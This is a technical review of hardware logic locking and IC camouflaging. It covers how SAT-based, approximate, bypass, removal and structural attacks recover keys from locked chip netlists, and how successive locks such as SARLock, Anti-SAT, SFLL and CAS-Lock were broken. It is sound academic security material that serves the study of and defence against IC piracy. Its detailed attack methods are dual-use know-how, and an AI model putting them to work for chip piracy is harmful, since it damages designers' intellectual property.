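El Massad and colleagues were responding to the 2013 claim that an attacker would need thousands of years to identify 63 well-chosen camouflaged gates. They call a set of inputs "discriminating" if the circuit's outputs for those inputs rule out every wrong combination of gate types. In a small example, two camouflaged gates could each be XOR, NAND or NOR, which gives nine combinations. One input cuts these to four, and a set of four inputs leaves only the correct one.

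They then camouflaged ten standard benchmark circuits with the 2013 clique method. For comparison, they camouflaged the same number of gates at random. Five of the circuits had at most ten camouflaged gates and were too small to be a real test. The attack took less than a second on each, but brute force would have been even faster. The other five were much larger. The brute-force estimates assume a billion tries per second.

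| Circuit | Gates | Camouflaged gates | Brute force would take more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5315 | 2,406 | 63 | 10^13 years |
| C7552 | 3,512 | 65 | 10^14 years |
| S5378 | 2,779 | 56 | 10^10 years |
| S9234 | 5,597 | 79 | 10^21 years |
| S38584 | 19,234 | 128 | 10^41 years |

The attack solved each one in less than 2,500 seconds (about 40 minutes) using MiniSat, a freely available solver. No circuit needed more than about 70 queries. The clique method seemed to offer no more protection than random placement, and on two of the five circuits the randomly camouflaged versions took longer on average.

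Adding more camouflage didn't help much either. El Massad and colleagues camouflaged all 160 gates of the small circuit C432 and still solved it. According to the slides for *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging*, camouflaging remained insecure even when the designer spent more than five times as much on it. El Massad and colleagues expected the attack to work on locked circuits too, but did not test this.

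### Four hundred and forty-one locked circuits

Subramanyan and colleagues tested their attack on 441 locked circuits, which they made by applying six schemes from the literature to benchmark circuits. The attack recovered a working key for 418 of them, or 95%, and all six schemes were vulnerable. Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, in *Security analysis of Anti-SAT*, later summarised the attack as breaking all the existing schemes within a few hours.

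Subramanyan and colleagues also developed an algorithm that recovers some of the key bits when the full attack doesn't finish. This is possible because the solver can check whether any key with a particular bit set to 0 fits the answers so far. If none does, that bit must be 1, even if the rest of the key is still unknown.

The failures are as interesting as the successes. According to Guin and Subramanyan, the circuit that resisted most was C2670, although it was small and the benchmarks also included multipliers and a circuit for the DES cipher. The reason was an AND-tree, a group of AND gates that together output 1 only when all of their inputs are 1. If the designer puts an XOR key gate on each input of a tree with *N* inputs, the output is

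(*x*₁ XOR *k*₁) AND (*x*₂ XOR *k*₂) AND … AND (*x*ₙ XOR *k*ₙ).

For any given input, exactly one key makes this output 1. The working chip outputs 1 for only one input. If the attacker tries any other input, the chip outputs 0 and the query eliminates only the key that would have produced a 1. On average, the attacker has to try about half of the 2^*N* possible inputs, which is about 500,000 queries for a tree with 20 inputs and about 9 × 10^18 for one with 64. The worked example is a very small version of this, built around an OR gate.

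Multipliers are difficult for a different reason. Most of a multiplier's output bits depend on many input bits through long chains of additions, and SAT solvers have trouble with such chains. The attacker may need only a few queries, but finding the next distinguishing input can take the solver a very long time.

Designers have since targeted both weaknesses of the attack. According to *Late Breaking Results* (2024), most later defences either increase the number of distinguishing inputs the attacker needs or make the miter harder to solve. The attack has become a standard test for any new lock.

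### Why worst-case hardness gave no protection

It may seem odd that a problem related to SAT turned out to be so easy. El Massad and colleagues proved that the attacker's work really is hard in the worst case. They divided it into two problems:

- Given some inputs and the chip's answers, is there a way to fill in the camouflaged gates that fits them all? This is NP-complete.
- Given some inputs and the chip's answers, do they rule out every wrong way of filling in the gates? This is co-NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as showing that a SAT formula has no solution. A "no" is quick to check, because two ways of filling in the gates that fit the answers but disagree on a new input are enough to prove it.

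The proof for the second problem builds an arbitrary SAT formula as a circuit and connects its output to both inputs of a single camouflaged gate that could be NAND, NOR or XNOR. When the formula is 0, all three gate types output 1. When the formula is 1, NAND and NOR output 0 but XNOR outputs 1. The circuit's output therefore depends on the gate type only for inputs that satisfy the formula. To find out whether any query can help identify the gate, the attacker has to find out whether the formula has a solution, which can be as hard as any SAT problem.

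For the first problem, they set each variable of the formula with the output of a camouflaged gate whose inputs are 0 and 1. A NAND gate then outputs 1 and a NOR gate outputs 0, so choosing the gate types is the same as choosing values for the variables. Finding gate types that make the circuit output 1 therefore means solving the formula.

In both proofs, the difficulty comes from the formula built into the circuit, not from the camouflaged gates. Such proofs show that some circuits are hard, provided that SAT is hard, but not that a typical arithmetic unit or controller is. Designers before 2015 did not try to create hard SAT formulas, and mostly did not create them by accident.

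Ordinary circuits are also likely to be fairly easy for SAT solvers. Chip companies routinely use these solvers to check that two versions of a circuit are equivalent, usually with a miter. So when attackers started using miters to find keys, developers had already spent years improving solvers on very similar problems. The formulas were also well within the size that modern solvers can handle. After 70 queries, the attacker's formula contains 142 copies of the circuit, two for the miter and two for each answer. For C5315, this makes about 340,000 gates and perhaps a million clauses, and the solver can simplify most of the copies immediately because their inputs are fixed.

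None of this proves that the attack will be fast on the next circuit. El Massad and colleagues suggested putting a hard formula inside the lock as a possible defence, and their complexity results don't rule this out. But a designer who wants this protection needs some reason to believe that the particular formula is hard, and the NP-completeness of the general problem doesn't provide one.

### Filling in missing bits

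The attack depends heavily on what the attacker already knows from the netlist, which provides most of the information about the circuit. The queries supply the few bits that the designer managed to hide. Someone who had only the working chip from the worked example would have to choose among all 256 Boolean functions with three inputs and one output, and would need to try all eight inputs to be certain. The locked netlist reduces the choice to four functions. For C5315, the netlist with its 63 camouflaged gates narrows the choice to 3^63 possibilities, and a few dozen well-chosen queries are enough to identify the right one.

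Ahmed and Shamsi note that the same method can also find unknown bits that come from incomplete reverse engineering rather than a lock. An analyst who can't identify a cell in a blurred microscope image can treat it like a camouflaged gate and work out what it is by querying a working copy of the chip. For decades, researchers in computational learning theory have studied how to find hidden bits in a known circuit by querying it, a problem that is older than logic locking.

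However, the attack doesn't explain what the circuit is for. The attacker has the complete netlist and can manufacture a perfect copy, but its thousands of gates and wires are unlabelled. The solver can prove that a key is correct without identifying which gates form an adder or control a memory, and a person couldn't learn this from the proof either, since it is a long chain of deductions about individual clauses. El Massad and colleagues describe grouping gates into adders, comparators and other modules as very different from their own work. This makes no difference to a pirate who wants to sell copies, but a competitor who wants to understand the design and improve on it faces the same problem as someone who takes apart a chip that was never locked.

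## Can a lock force the attacker to make exponentially many queries?

C2670 resisted the SAT attack in 2015 because it contained an AND-tree, for which most queries eliminate only one key. Designers soon began to produce this effect on purpose. One method, which Shamsi and colleagues describe in their 2019 survey, is to find an AND-tree already in the circuit and put key gates on its inputs. Not every circuit has a suitable tree, so two locks from 2016, SARLock and Anti-SAT, add their own. Both force the SAT attack to make exponentially many queries, but a chip with a wrong key then works almost perfectly.

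### SARLock

Sinanoglu, Yasin and Rajendra (2020), in *System, method and computer-accessible medium for satisfiability attack resistant logic locking*, a patent, describe SARLock as three additions to a circuit: a comparator, a mask and an XOR gate. In the comparator, an XNOR gate for each input bit outputs 1 if that bit equals the matching key bit. A tree of AND gates combines the results, so the comparator outputs 1 only when the whole input equals the whole key. For a fixed key, this is a point function, a function that takes an unusual value on one input only. The comparator's signal goes to the XOR gate, which flips one of the circuit's outputs. The mask blocks the signal if the key is correct. With *k*\* as the correct key,

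flip = (*i* = *k*) AND (*k* ≠ *k*\*).

Suppose a designer locks the three-input function (*a* AND *b*) OR *c* in this way and chooses 110 as the correct key. The table shows the output for every input and key, with wrong outputs in bold.

| input *abc* | working chip | key 000 | key 001 | key 010 | key 011 | key 100 | key 101 | key 110 | key 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
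| 001 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

Each row has at most one wrong output, so each query can eliminate at most one key. The SAT attack therefore needs seven queries to eliminate all seven wrong keys. With *l* key bits, it needs 2^*l* − 1 queries.

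Sinanoglu and colleagues confirmed this on 11 benchmark circuits. With 10 key bits, the attack made 1,023 queries on every circuit and took about 30 to 80 seconds. With 14 key bits, it made 16,383 queries and took between 1.7 and 3.4 hours. Each extra bit doubles the number of queries and typically multiplies the running time by three or four, because the solver has to handle a growing list of constraints. The attack broke strong logic locking with keys of the same lengths in less than a second, after at most 13 queries. SARLock adds only 3*l* + 2 gates for a key of *l* bits, or 194 for a 64-bit key.

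### Anti-SAT

Anti-SAT, which Xie and Srivastava (2016), in *Mitigating SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, introduced, needs no mask. It has two blocks that share the same *n* input bits *X* but have separate *n*-bit keys, *K*₁ and *K*₂. The first block XORs each input bit with a bit of *K*₁ and feeds the results into a function *g*. The second does the same with *K*₂ but computes the opposite of *g*. An AND gate joins the two blocks:

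flip = *g*(*X* XOR *K*₁) AND NOT *g*(*X* XOR *K*₂).

If *K*₁ = *K*₂, the two blocks always give opposite outputs and nothing flips. Every matching pair is therefore a correct key, so 2^*n* of the 2^(2*n*) keys are correct. The usual choice for *g* is a large AND gate, which makes the second block a NAND gate. The first block then outputs 1 only for the input that differs from *K*₁ in every bit, so each wrong key gives a wrong output on exactly one input.

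Xie and Srivastava's lower bound on the number of queries comes from counting keys. Let *p* be the number of *n*-bit values for which *g* outputs 1. A given input exposes a wrong key only if *K*₁ makes the first *g* equal to 1, which *p* values do, and *K*₂ makes the second *g* equal to 0, which 2^*n* − *p* values do. One query therefore eliminates at most *p* × (2^*n* − *p*) keys. If the matching pairs are the only correct keys, the attack has to eliminate 2^(2*n*) − 2^*n* keys, and the number of queries is at least

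(2^(2*n*) − 2^*n*) / (*p* × (2^*n* − *p*)).

For an AND gate, *p* = 1 and the bound is 2^*n*, so the attacker has to try every possible input. *Generalized SAT-Attack-Resistant Logic Locking* (Zhou and Zhang, 2021) gives the example of a block with four inputs and 240 wrong keys. Each query eliminates 15 of those keys, so the attack needs all 16 inputs. If *g* output 1 for half of all values, the bound would fall to just under four queries, no matter how long the key is.

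A block with 64 inputs requires 2^64 queries, which would take about 585 years at a billion a second. The attacks on SARLock with 14 key bits were far slower, making between one and three queries a second.

### What a wrong key does to the chip

With either lock, a wrong key causes an error on only one input in 2^*n*. If a pirate loads a random key into a chip with a 64-input block and feeds the chip a billion random inputs a second, it will make a mistake about once every 585 years. Having 2^64 possible inputs keeps the attacker from finding the exact function, but it also keeps customers from noticing that the key is wrong.

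Real inputs aren't random, and some errors are worse than others. Sinanoglu and colleagues recommend SARLock for the control units of processors, where a single flipped bit can disrupt a whole sequence of operations. But that only happens if the one bad input comes up in use, and a pirate whose chip fails can try another key. Errors matter less in circuits that designers deliberately make slightly inaccurate to save power, such as some that run neural networks. *On the Limitations of Logic Locking the Approximate Circuits* reports experiments in which such circuits still gave acceptable results with an incorrect key, and concludes that locks like SARLock are unsuitable for them.

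### Compound locks

Designers knew about this weakness from the start, so they made compound locks, which add a traditional lock with a high error rate to SARLock or Anti-SAT. In Sinanoglu and colleagues' version, one half of the key, *K*₁, goes to ordinary key gates placed by strong logic locking. A small scrambling circuit mixes *K*₁ with the other half, *K*₂, and SARLock's comparator checks the input against the mixture. A wrong *K*₁ causes frequent errors, and SARLock is supposed to keep the attacker from finding the correct *K*₁.

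Extrapolating from shorter keys, they estimated that the SAT attack would need 4.3 billion queries and about 100 years to break the compound lock with a 64-bit key. Against strong logic locking alone, it would need 26 queries and less than a second. The compound lock enlarged the circuits by about 35% on average and raised their power use by 61%, only slightly more than strong logic locking alone.

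The estimate assumes that the attacker needs a key that is correct for every input. But an attacker who finds the right *K*₁ and guesses *K*₂ already has a key with an exponentially small error rate. Zhou, Shen and Rezaei call this an approximate key in *A Comparative Investigation of Approximate Attacks on Logic Encryptions*.

### AppSAT

AppSAT is an attack that looks for such a key. Shamsi, Meade and colleagues (2018), in *On the Approximation Resiliency of Logic Locking and IC Camouflaging Schemes*, start with the ordinary SAT attack and interrupt it after every 12 queries. The attacker then:

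1. asks the solver for any key that fits the answers so far;
2. tests this key on 50 random inputs and compares the outputs with those of a working chip;
3. adds every input on which they differ to the solver's constraints;
4. stops if the share of errors has stayed below a threshold for several checks in a row, and otherwise goes on with the SAT attack.

The random inputs matter because in a compound lock nearly every input distinguishes some pair of keys, so the solver can get stuck eliminating the point function's keys one by one. In a test on small circuits with nine inputs, adding Anti-SAT greatly delayed the plain SAT attack in reaching a good approximation, and making ten random queries per round reduced the delay. A random input will often expose a key that fails on a tenth of all inputs, though it is very unlikely to expose one that fails on only a single input.

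Shamsi and colleagues locked 71 benchmark circuits with Anti-SAT and randomly placed XOR key gates. AppSAT recovered a correct setting of the random key gates in 68 of them, and never needed more than 1,200 queries. Two of the three failures were on C2670, whose own AND-tree hid some of the key bits. Even in these cases, the recovered circuit closely approximated the original.

AppSAT's stopping rule guarantees less than these results show. With the settings Shamsi and colleagues used, AppSAT stops after six good checks in a row, a total of 300 random inputs. A key that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing all 300. They got stronger evidence by afterwards checking the recovered key bits with a solver, which a real attacker could not do without the original netlist.

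### Double DIP

Shen and Zhou's *Double DIP* attacks SARLock's compound lock more directly. "DIP" is short for "differentiating input pattern", their name for a distinguishing input. The attack uses an input only if at least two of the remaining keys give one output and at least two give another, so each query eliminates at least two wrong keys whichever output the working chip produces.

SARLock alone has no such input, because in every row of the table above, at most one key disagrees with the others. So once the attack has solved the traditional part of a compound lock, it finds no more acceptable inputs and stops. The key that remains is wrong on at most a few inputs.

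Shamsi and colleagues point out that a designer can defeat this test by adding one dummy key bit, connected to nothing. Every key then becomes a pair of keys that behave identically, so every distinguishing input passes. Anti-SAT already has this property on a large scale, because many of its keys fail on the same input. Shen and Zhou acknowledge that when several values of *K*₁ are correct, Double DIP may take about as many queries as the SAT attack, unless the attacker can separate the two parts of the key. AppSAT avoids both problems because it measures the error rate instead of relying on a pattern in the table.

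### The bypass attack

An attacker who wants the exact function can repair an approximate one. In the bypass attack, the attacker picks two keys and uses the solver to list every input on which they give different outputs. The attacker then queries the chip on those inputs and adds a small circuit to the version unlocked with one of the keys, correcting its output wherever it is wrong.

In the SARLock table, suppose the two keys are 000 and 101. They give different outputs only on the inputs 000 and 101. On the input 000, the working chip outputs 0 but the key 000 gives a 1. On the input 101, the chip's output matches that key's. So the attacker uses the key 000 and adds a comparator that flips the output when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0. The result is right on all eight inputs, though the attacker never learns the correct key. With 64 inputs and 64 key bits, the attacker still needs only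 two queries instead of 2^64 − 1, plus a 64-bit comparator.

Bypassing only works if the two keys disagree on few inputs, so an attacker must first defeat the traditional part of a compound lock. In *SAT-based Bit-flipping Attack on Logic Encryptions*, Shen, Rezaei and Zhou use a SAT solver to separate the two groups of key bits, run the SAT attack on the traditional group, and bypass the rest. Their attack returned fully correct circuits and took much less time than other advanced attacks.

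Shamsi and colleagues mention a cruder repair, in which the attacker builds three copies of the locked circuit with different keys and takes a majority vote. Two different SARLock keys never fail on the same input, so at least two copies are always right. The resulting circuit is three times as large. An attacker who can find and remove the locking circuitry doesn't need either repair.

### The trade-off between errors and queries

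AppSAT's success doesn't depend on a flaw in Anti-SAT or SARLock. The bound on random queries that helped to explain the SAT attack's speed shows that the same problem affects every lock. Of the wrong keys that fail on at least a share *e* of inputs, fewer than 2^*l* × (1 − *e*)^*q* are expected to survive *q* random queries, and the probability that any survive is no higher than this number. To make it at most *d*, the attacker needs no more than about

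*q* = (1/*e*) × (*l* × ln 2 + ln(1/*d*))

random queries. For a 128-bit key, with *e* and *d* both 1%, this is about 9,300. A 256-bit key only raises it to about 18,200.

The formula makes no assumption about how the lock works. After 9,300 queries, there is a 99% chance that every remaining key is right on more than 99% of inputs. If every wrong key fails on more than 1% of inputs, only correct keys remain. A designer who wants to force exponentially many queries therefore has to accept some wrong keys with exponentially small error rates. Greater accuracy also takes more queries, about 93 million for an error rate below one in a million.

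In 2017, Hai Zhou of Northwestern University tried to find the exact tradeoff between the number of queries needed to break a lock and the number of inputs on which wrong keys fail. He considered locks with as many key bits (*l*) as input bits (*n*), where each wrong key fails on *X* inputs. According to his bound, the smallest number of queries that eliminates every wrong key is at most (2^*n* + 2^*l*)/*X*. If each wrong key fails on 1% of inputs, some set of at most 200 queries would therefore eliminate them all.

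Shamsi and colleagues found an error in Zhou's proof. They recast the question in terms of hypergraphs, which are graphs whose edges can join any number of points. Each input is a point, and each wrong key is an edge that joins the inputs on which that key fails. The attacker needs the smallest set of points that touches every edge. The known general limits for this problem are looser than Zhou's, one of them by a factor of ln *X*, and the exact limit is an open problem. The correction doesn't help designers much, because the number of queries is still roughly inversely proportional to the error rate.

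They also proposed a lock that lets the designer choose a point in between. Diversified tree logic replaces some of the AND gates in the comparator's tree with XOR, OR or NAND gates, so that the tree outputs 1 for more inputs. *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* (2019) calculates that with XOR gates throughout one layer of the tree, the error rate can rise as high as about 1 in 2^(*l*/2), while the number of queries falls to about 2^(*l*/2). With a 64-bit key, a pirated chip that handles a billion random inputs a second would make a mistake about every four seconds. But an attacker who could make a billion queries a second would need only about four seconds to collect enough answers to find the key.

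OR gates appear to offer a better tradeoff between errors and queries. Shamsi and colleagues report that *t* of them multiply the number of errors by 3^*t* but divide the number of queries by only 2^*t*. They locked the benchmark circuit C432 with a 25-input tree that contained ten OR gates, and the SAT attack reached its two-hour time limit. Each wrong key failed on 59,049 of the 2^25 input combinations, or 0.18%. They state that finding the key requires 2^15 (32,768) queries. That can't be the minimum, because by the formula above, about 12,500 random queries would have a 99% chance of eliminating every wrong key.

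### Enough answers, but no key

The formula gives the number of queries needed to determine the key, or a close approximation of it. It doesn't show how to find a key that fits the answers, which is NP-complete in general. For example, with a standard cipher that has a 128-bit key, every wrong key scrambles the output, and two known input-output pairs are normally enough to single out the right one. But nobody knows a practical way to compute the key from those pairs.

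A lock could therefore have a high error rate and still be secure if the problem given to the SAT solver were hard enough. This explains how *Novel Logic Encryption Designs for Integrated Circuit Protection*, Northwestern University's summary of Zhou's work, can claim both a high error rate for every wrong key and exponential attack time. Zhou's proposals include a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, so the attack would be hard because of the computation. But Shen and Zhou wrote in 2017 that no solid proposal of this kind existed, because nobody knew in general how to create a hard SAT problem on purpose.

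AppSAT needs so few queries that computation was rarely an obstacle on the benchmarks. It gives the solver only those answers to random queries that contradict the current key. An attacker can therefore check a key against millions of inputs while the formula grows by a few constraints at a time.

### An impossibility result and the replies to it

Shamsi, Pan and Jin (2019) took computation into account in *On the Impossibility of Approximation-Resilient Circuit Locking*. Using long-standing results from computational learning theory, they proved that for large classes of circuits, no lock can make it exponentially hard to approximate the hidden function. The result assumes that the attacker has a working chip, so it does not apply to a foundry that has only the netlist. It also covers only circuits whose functions can be learned from queries alone, which excludes many circuits. The result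 concerns only approximation, and the same paper shows that a lock whose size grows only polynomially can provably prevent exact recovery and achieve a weaker form of resistance to approximation.

Zhou and Zhang dispute that a higher error rate must reduce the number of queries. In their generalised version of Anti-SAT, many wrong keys fail on many inputs, which raises the average error rate, and every input also exposes at least one wrong key that no other input exposes. The SAT attack therefore still has to try all 2^*n* inputs to recover the exact function. But random queries quickly eliminate the keys that fail on many inputs. The keys that remain each fail on just one input, so they are as useful to a pirate as a wrong SARLock key.

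Others try to make each error do more damage. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues argue in *Strong Anti-SAT* that earlier locks of this type don't inject enough error into the circuit. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (2021) also describes a lock meant to make wrong keys fail on few inputs but noticeably harm the application running on the chip. The trade-off allows this because an error rate counts all inputs equally, while a real program uses some far more than others.

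But the attacker can adapt in the same way. The formula holds for any method of choosing inputs at random, as long as *e* is measured with the same method. If the attacker draws queries from the chip's normal workload, 9,300 will probably eliminate every 128-bit key that fails on more than 1% of that workload. The designer's best remaining option is to make wrong keys fail on an input that is too rare for the attacker to sample but on which a failure does serious harm.

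## Can the attacker find and remove the locking circuitry?

The proofs that SARLock and Anti-SAT resist queries depend on the outputs each key produces, not on how the gates are arranged. But the attacker has the netlist, and in both locks the added circuitry joins the original circuit at a single wire, which carries the signal that flips an output. With a correct key, this signal is always 0. An attacker who finds the wire can fix it at 0 and delete the gates that feed only that wire, which restores the original circuit without a key. This structural attack may not require a working chip.

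### Skewed wires in Anti-SAT

The gate that produces Anti-SAT's flip signal has one input that is almost always 0, from the large AND gate, and one that is almost always 1, from the large NAND gate. In *Removal Attacks on Logic Locking and Camouflaging Techniques*, Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues describe an attack that searches the netlist for this unusual combination.

If every input and key bit of a four-input Anti-SAT block is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each XOR gate at the front of the block outputs 1 half of the time. The four-input AND gate outputs 1 with probability (1/2)^4 = 1/16, and the NAND gate with probability 15/16. A wire's skew is its probability of carrying a 1, minus one half, so these two wires have skews of −0.4375 and +0.4375, a difference of 0.875. Two ordinary wires that each carry a 1 half of the time have a difference of 0. For a block with *n* inputs, the difference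 is 1 − 2 × (1/2)^*n*, which is 0.99997 when *n* = 16.

The attacker calculates the skew of every wire, picks the gate whose inputs differ most in skew, and checks that the lock's key inputs all lead to it. In the small block, the flip signal is 1 with probability 1/16 × 15/16, about 6%, so the attacker takes its correct value to be 0. Yasin and colleagues tried this on 17 circuits that combined Anti-SAT with fault-based key gates, and found the right gate in all of them. Most circuits took seconds, and the largest, with about 224,500 gates, took less than an hour and a half. After this step, the SAT attack can find the key bits for the remaining key gates.

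A longer key makes this attack easier because it makes the two wires more skewed. Anti-SAT can't resist both this attack and the SAT attack, because a function *g* that outputs 1 for about half of all values would remove the skew but would no longer force the SAT attack to make many queries.

Xie and Srivastava expected attackers to look for the block, so they proposed disguising it with extra key gates and multiplexers. An XOR key gate near the end of the AND tree resets the wire's probability of being 1 to one half, which defeats the simple search. Yasin and colleagues got around this with AppSAT. As AppSAT runs, the key bits of the traditional lock settle on fixed values, while many of Anti-SAT's keep changing. The attacker traces the changing bits forward to the gate where they meet, about half through each input. This version of the attack requires a working chip, but it recovers the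 exact circuit.

### Building the error into the circuit

TTLock, from 2017, counters removal attacks differently. The designer changes the original circuit so that it gives the wrong output on one secret input, then adds a keyed unit that repairs the error. An attacker can easily find the repair unit by following the key inputs and delete it, but the remaining circuit still gives the wrong output on the secret input.

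Take the function (*a* AND *b*) OR *c* again and choose 110 as the secret input. The correct output there is 1, so the designer changes it to 0. The altered function then equals *c* on all eight inputs, so the design software can reduce the whole circuit to a single wire. The repair unit compares the input with the key and flips the output if they match:

*y* = *c* XOR (*abc* = *k*₁*k*₂*k*₃).

The key 110 repairs the error. Any other key leaves it in place and adds a second error on the input equal to that key. Querying the input 110 would rule out every wrong key at once, but the attacker doesn't know which input to try, and querying any other input rules out only one key.

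With TTLock, a pirate who deletes the repair unit still gets a circuit with just one error. Stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL), also from 2017, generalises the idea so that the factory's circuit can be wrong more often. In the version called SFLL-HD, the altered circuit is wrong on every input whose Hamming distance from the key is exactly *h*, which means that it differs from the key in *h* bits. TTLock is the case *h* = 0. With a *k*-bit key, as *Threats on Logic Locking* (2019) explains, the number of protected inputs is the binomial coefficient

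C(*k*, *h*) = *k*! / (*h*! × (*k* − *h*)!).

SFLL's designers derived a security level of *k* − ⌈log₂ C(*k*, *h*)⌉ bits against the SAT attack. At a level of *s* bits, an attacker who makes *q* queries should succeed with probability at most about *q*/2^*s*. The table gives the values for a 64-bit key.

| Distance *h* | Protected inputs | Share of all inputs | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TTLock) | 1 | 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 | 64 bits |
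| 8 | 4.4 × 10^9 | 1 in 4.2 billion | 31 bits |
| 16 | 4.9 × 10^14 | 1 in 38,000 | 15 bits |
| 21 | 4.1 × 10^16 | 1 in 450 | 8 bits |

This is the familiar trade-off between errors and queries. At *h* = 21, the factory's circuit is noticeably faulty, but an attacker may need only a few hundred queries to find the key.

### Reading the key out of the altered circuit

The altered circuit has to recognise the inputs on which it should be wrong, so the secret input has to be somewhere in the netlist, and some of the gates depend on which key the designer chose. *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (Sirone and Subramanyan, 2018) uses this to recover the key with an attack called FALL. The attack assumes an untrusted foundry that knows which lock the designer used and the value of *h*. It has five steps.

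1. Find the comparators in the repair unit. The attacker lists every wire that depends on exactly one key input and one ordinary input, and uses a SAT solver to check which of them compute XOR or XNOR. This shows which key bit belongs to which input.
2. List the wires that depend on all of those ordinary inputs, on no other inputs, and on no key bits. One of them should carry the signal that creates the errors.
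3. Work out a possible key from the function that each of these wires computes.
4. Check with a SAT solver that the wire computes exactly the function that this key would require.
5. If several keys remain, use a working chip to decide between them.

For TTLock, the third step is simple. If the secret input is 110, the wire computes *a* AND *b* AND NOT *c*. Changing *a* or *b* from 0 to 1 can turn this signal on but never off, so the first two key bits are 1. Changing *c* from 0 to 1 can only turn it off, so the third bit is 0.

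SFLL-HD takes more work. Suppose the key is 110 and *h* = 1. The wire then carries a 1 for the inputs 010, 100 and 111, each of which differs from the key in one bit. Any two of these inputs differ from each other in two bits, because each differs from the key in a different place. Where the two agree, they also match the key. The inputs 100 and 111 share a first bit of 1, 010 and 111 share a second bit of 1, and 010 and 100 share a third bit of 0. A solver can find such pairs without listing all the protected inputs.

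The last step is a modified SAT attack in which one of the two keys being compared must come from the shortlist. It returns a correct key from the shortlist or shows that the shortlist doesn't contain one. An attacker can also use it to check guesses from any other method, including machine learning.

Sirone and Subramanyan locked each of 20 benchmark circuits with four values of *h* and broke 65 of the 80 locked circuits. For 58 of these, the analysis produced a single key, so the attacker would not need a working chip. The analysis broke every circuit in which *h* was an eighth or a quarter of the key length, and 18 of the 20 locked with TTLock. The other two TTLock circuits had keys of only 10 bits, and the design software had merged the error-making gates completely into the rest of the circuit, as in the three-input example. The plain SAT attack broke both. Sirone and Subramanyan doubt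 that software can merge gates this completely for more than about 16 inputs.

In the remaining 13 failures, the solver ran out of time. All were at the highest setting, where *h* is a third of the key length. By the designers' formula, a 64-bit key at that setting provides only 8 bits of security against queries.

### What the designers had proved

SFLL's designers published it as "provably secure". According to *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes*, the claim covered its error rate and its resistance to SAT attacks and removal. The proofs didn't cover an attacker who reads the key from the faulty part of the circuit, as FALL does. The query bound still correctly limits what an attacker can learn from a chip's outputs, and the claim about removal still holds because deleting the repair unit leaves a faulty circuit.

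SFLL's designers started with a list of attacks and proved something about each, whereas a cipher designer would usually define what the attacker has and what counts as a break, then try to rule out every efficient method. Chhotaray and Shrimpton blame the field's repeated failures on its lack of formal definitions. They quote Sirone and Subramanyan, who concluded that "all logic locking schemes appear to be vulnerable to attack" because the field had not adopted cryptography's notions of provable security.

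### CAS-Lock

CAS-Lock soon went through the same sequence of proof, attack and repair. It has the same two-block layout as Anti-SAT but replaces the large AND gate with a chain of alternating AND and OR gates. Its designers argued that the chain would cause more errors and avoid the extreme skew while still resisting the SAT attack.

The first attack, in 2019, worked without the netlist. Any key with two equal halves was correct, as in Anti-SAT, so an attacker could load the same bits into both. The designers then added random inversions, so the two halves of a correct key had to differ in a secret pattern.

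*Breaking CAS-Lock and Its Variants by Exploiting Structural Traces* (Sengupta, Limaye and Sinanoglu, 2021) describes two attacks that break this version. The first starts at the locked output and moves backwards along the wires for as long as every key input leads to the current wire. The last such wire carries the flip signal. One query to a working chip shows whether the wire's correct value is 0 or 1. This attack recovered 14 of 15 circuits in about 13 seconds each and failed on the other, which had more than 100,000 gates.

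The second attack recovers the key. The software leaves each bit of one half of the key connected to the same wire as its partner in the other half, so the attacker can pair them. The attacker then sets one bit of each pair to 0 and runs the SAT attack on the rest. This works because the bound on queries depends on both halves being unknown. In Anti-SAT with a large AND gate, for example, fixing the first half makes every wrong choice of the second half fail on the same input, so a single query can rule them all out. Sengupta and colleagues recovered a key for all 15 CAS-Lock circuits, using at most 208 queries for 64-bit keys, compared with a predicted 2^32, and at most 1,379 for 160-bit keys, compared with a predicted 2^80.

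CAS-Lock's designers also proposed a stronger version, Mirrored CAS-Lock, based on the idea behind TTLock. One copy of the block, with the secret key built in, causes errors, and a second copy with key inputs cancels them out. Sengupta and colleagues found the built-in copy by looking for a wire that depends on the right number of inputs, has few enough gates behind it, and sits at the end of a chain. They then ran the SAT attack on the second copy, using a simulation of the first as the oracle. They didn't need a working chip because the first copy was in the netlist. The attack broke 14 of 15 circuits, with between 68 and 6,646 queries.

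### What the design software leaves behind

The designers of these locks relied on synthesis tools, the software that turns a circuit description into gates, to blend the locking circuitry into the rest of the chip. These tools are designed to reduce a circuit's area, power use and delay, not to hide parts of it. Sengupta and colleagues repeated their search for the built-in block on circuits synthesized with two leading commercial tools, Synopsys Design Compiler and Cadence RTL Compiler. Each tool hid the block in only one of the 15 circuits, a different one for each tool.

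In a broader study, *Does Logic Locking Work with EDA Tools?* (2021), Han, Yasin and Rajendran concluded that it does not. Their attack looks for "sparse prime implicants". An implicant is a partial setting of the inputs that is enough to make the output 1, and it is prime if every bit in it is necessary. When a designer changes the output for one isolated input, this often creates a long implicant that has little in common with the others and reveals the secret input. EDA tools tend to preserve this implicant in recognisable gates. Han and colleagues reported that their attack broke all the locks of this type, whichever tool had processed the circuit.

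Valkyrie (2022), by Limaye, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, made it routine to inspect locked circuits in this way. The diagnostic program finds the wires through which a lock causes or repairs errors, but it doesn't find the key. Its collection of locked circuits became a test for later attacks.

One of these was KRATT, which Aksoy, Yasin and Pagliarini (2023), in *KRATT*, based on the same kind of formula that EPIC's inventors had hoped would protect them. KRATT cuts out the part of the netlist that all the key inputs pass through. It then asks a solver for quantified Boolean formulas whether

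there exists a key such that, for all inputs, the flip signal has the same value.

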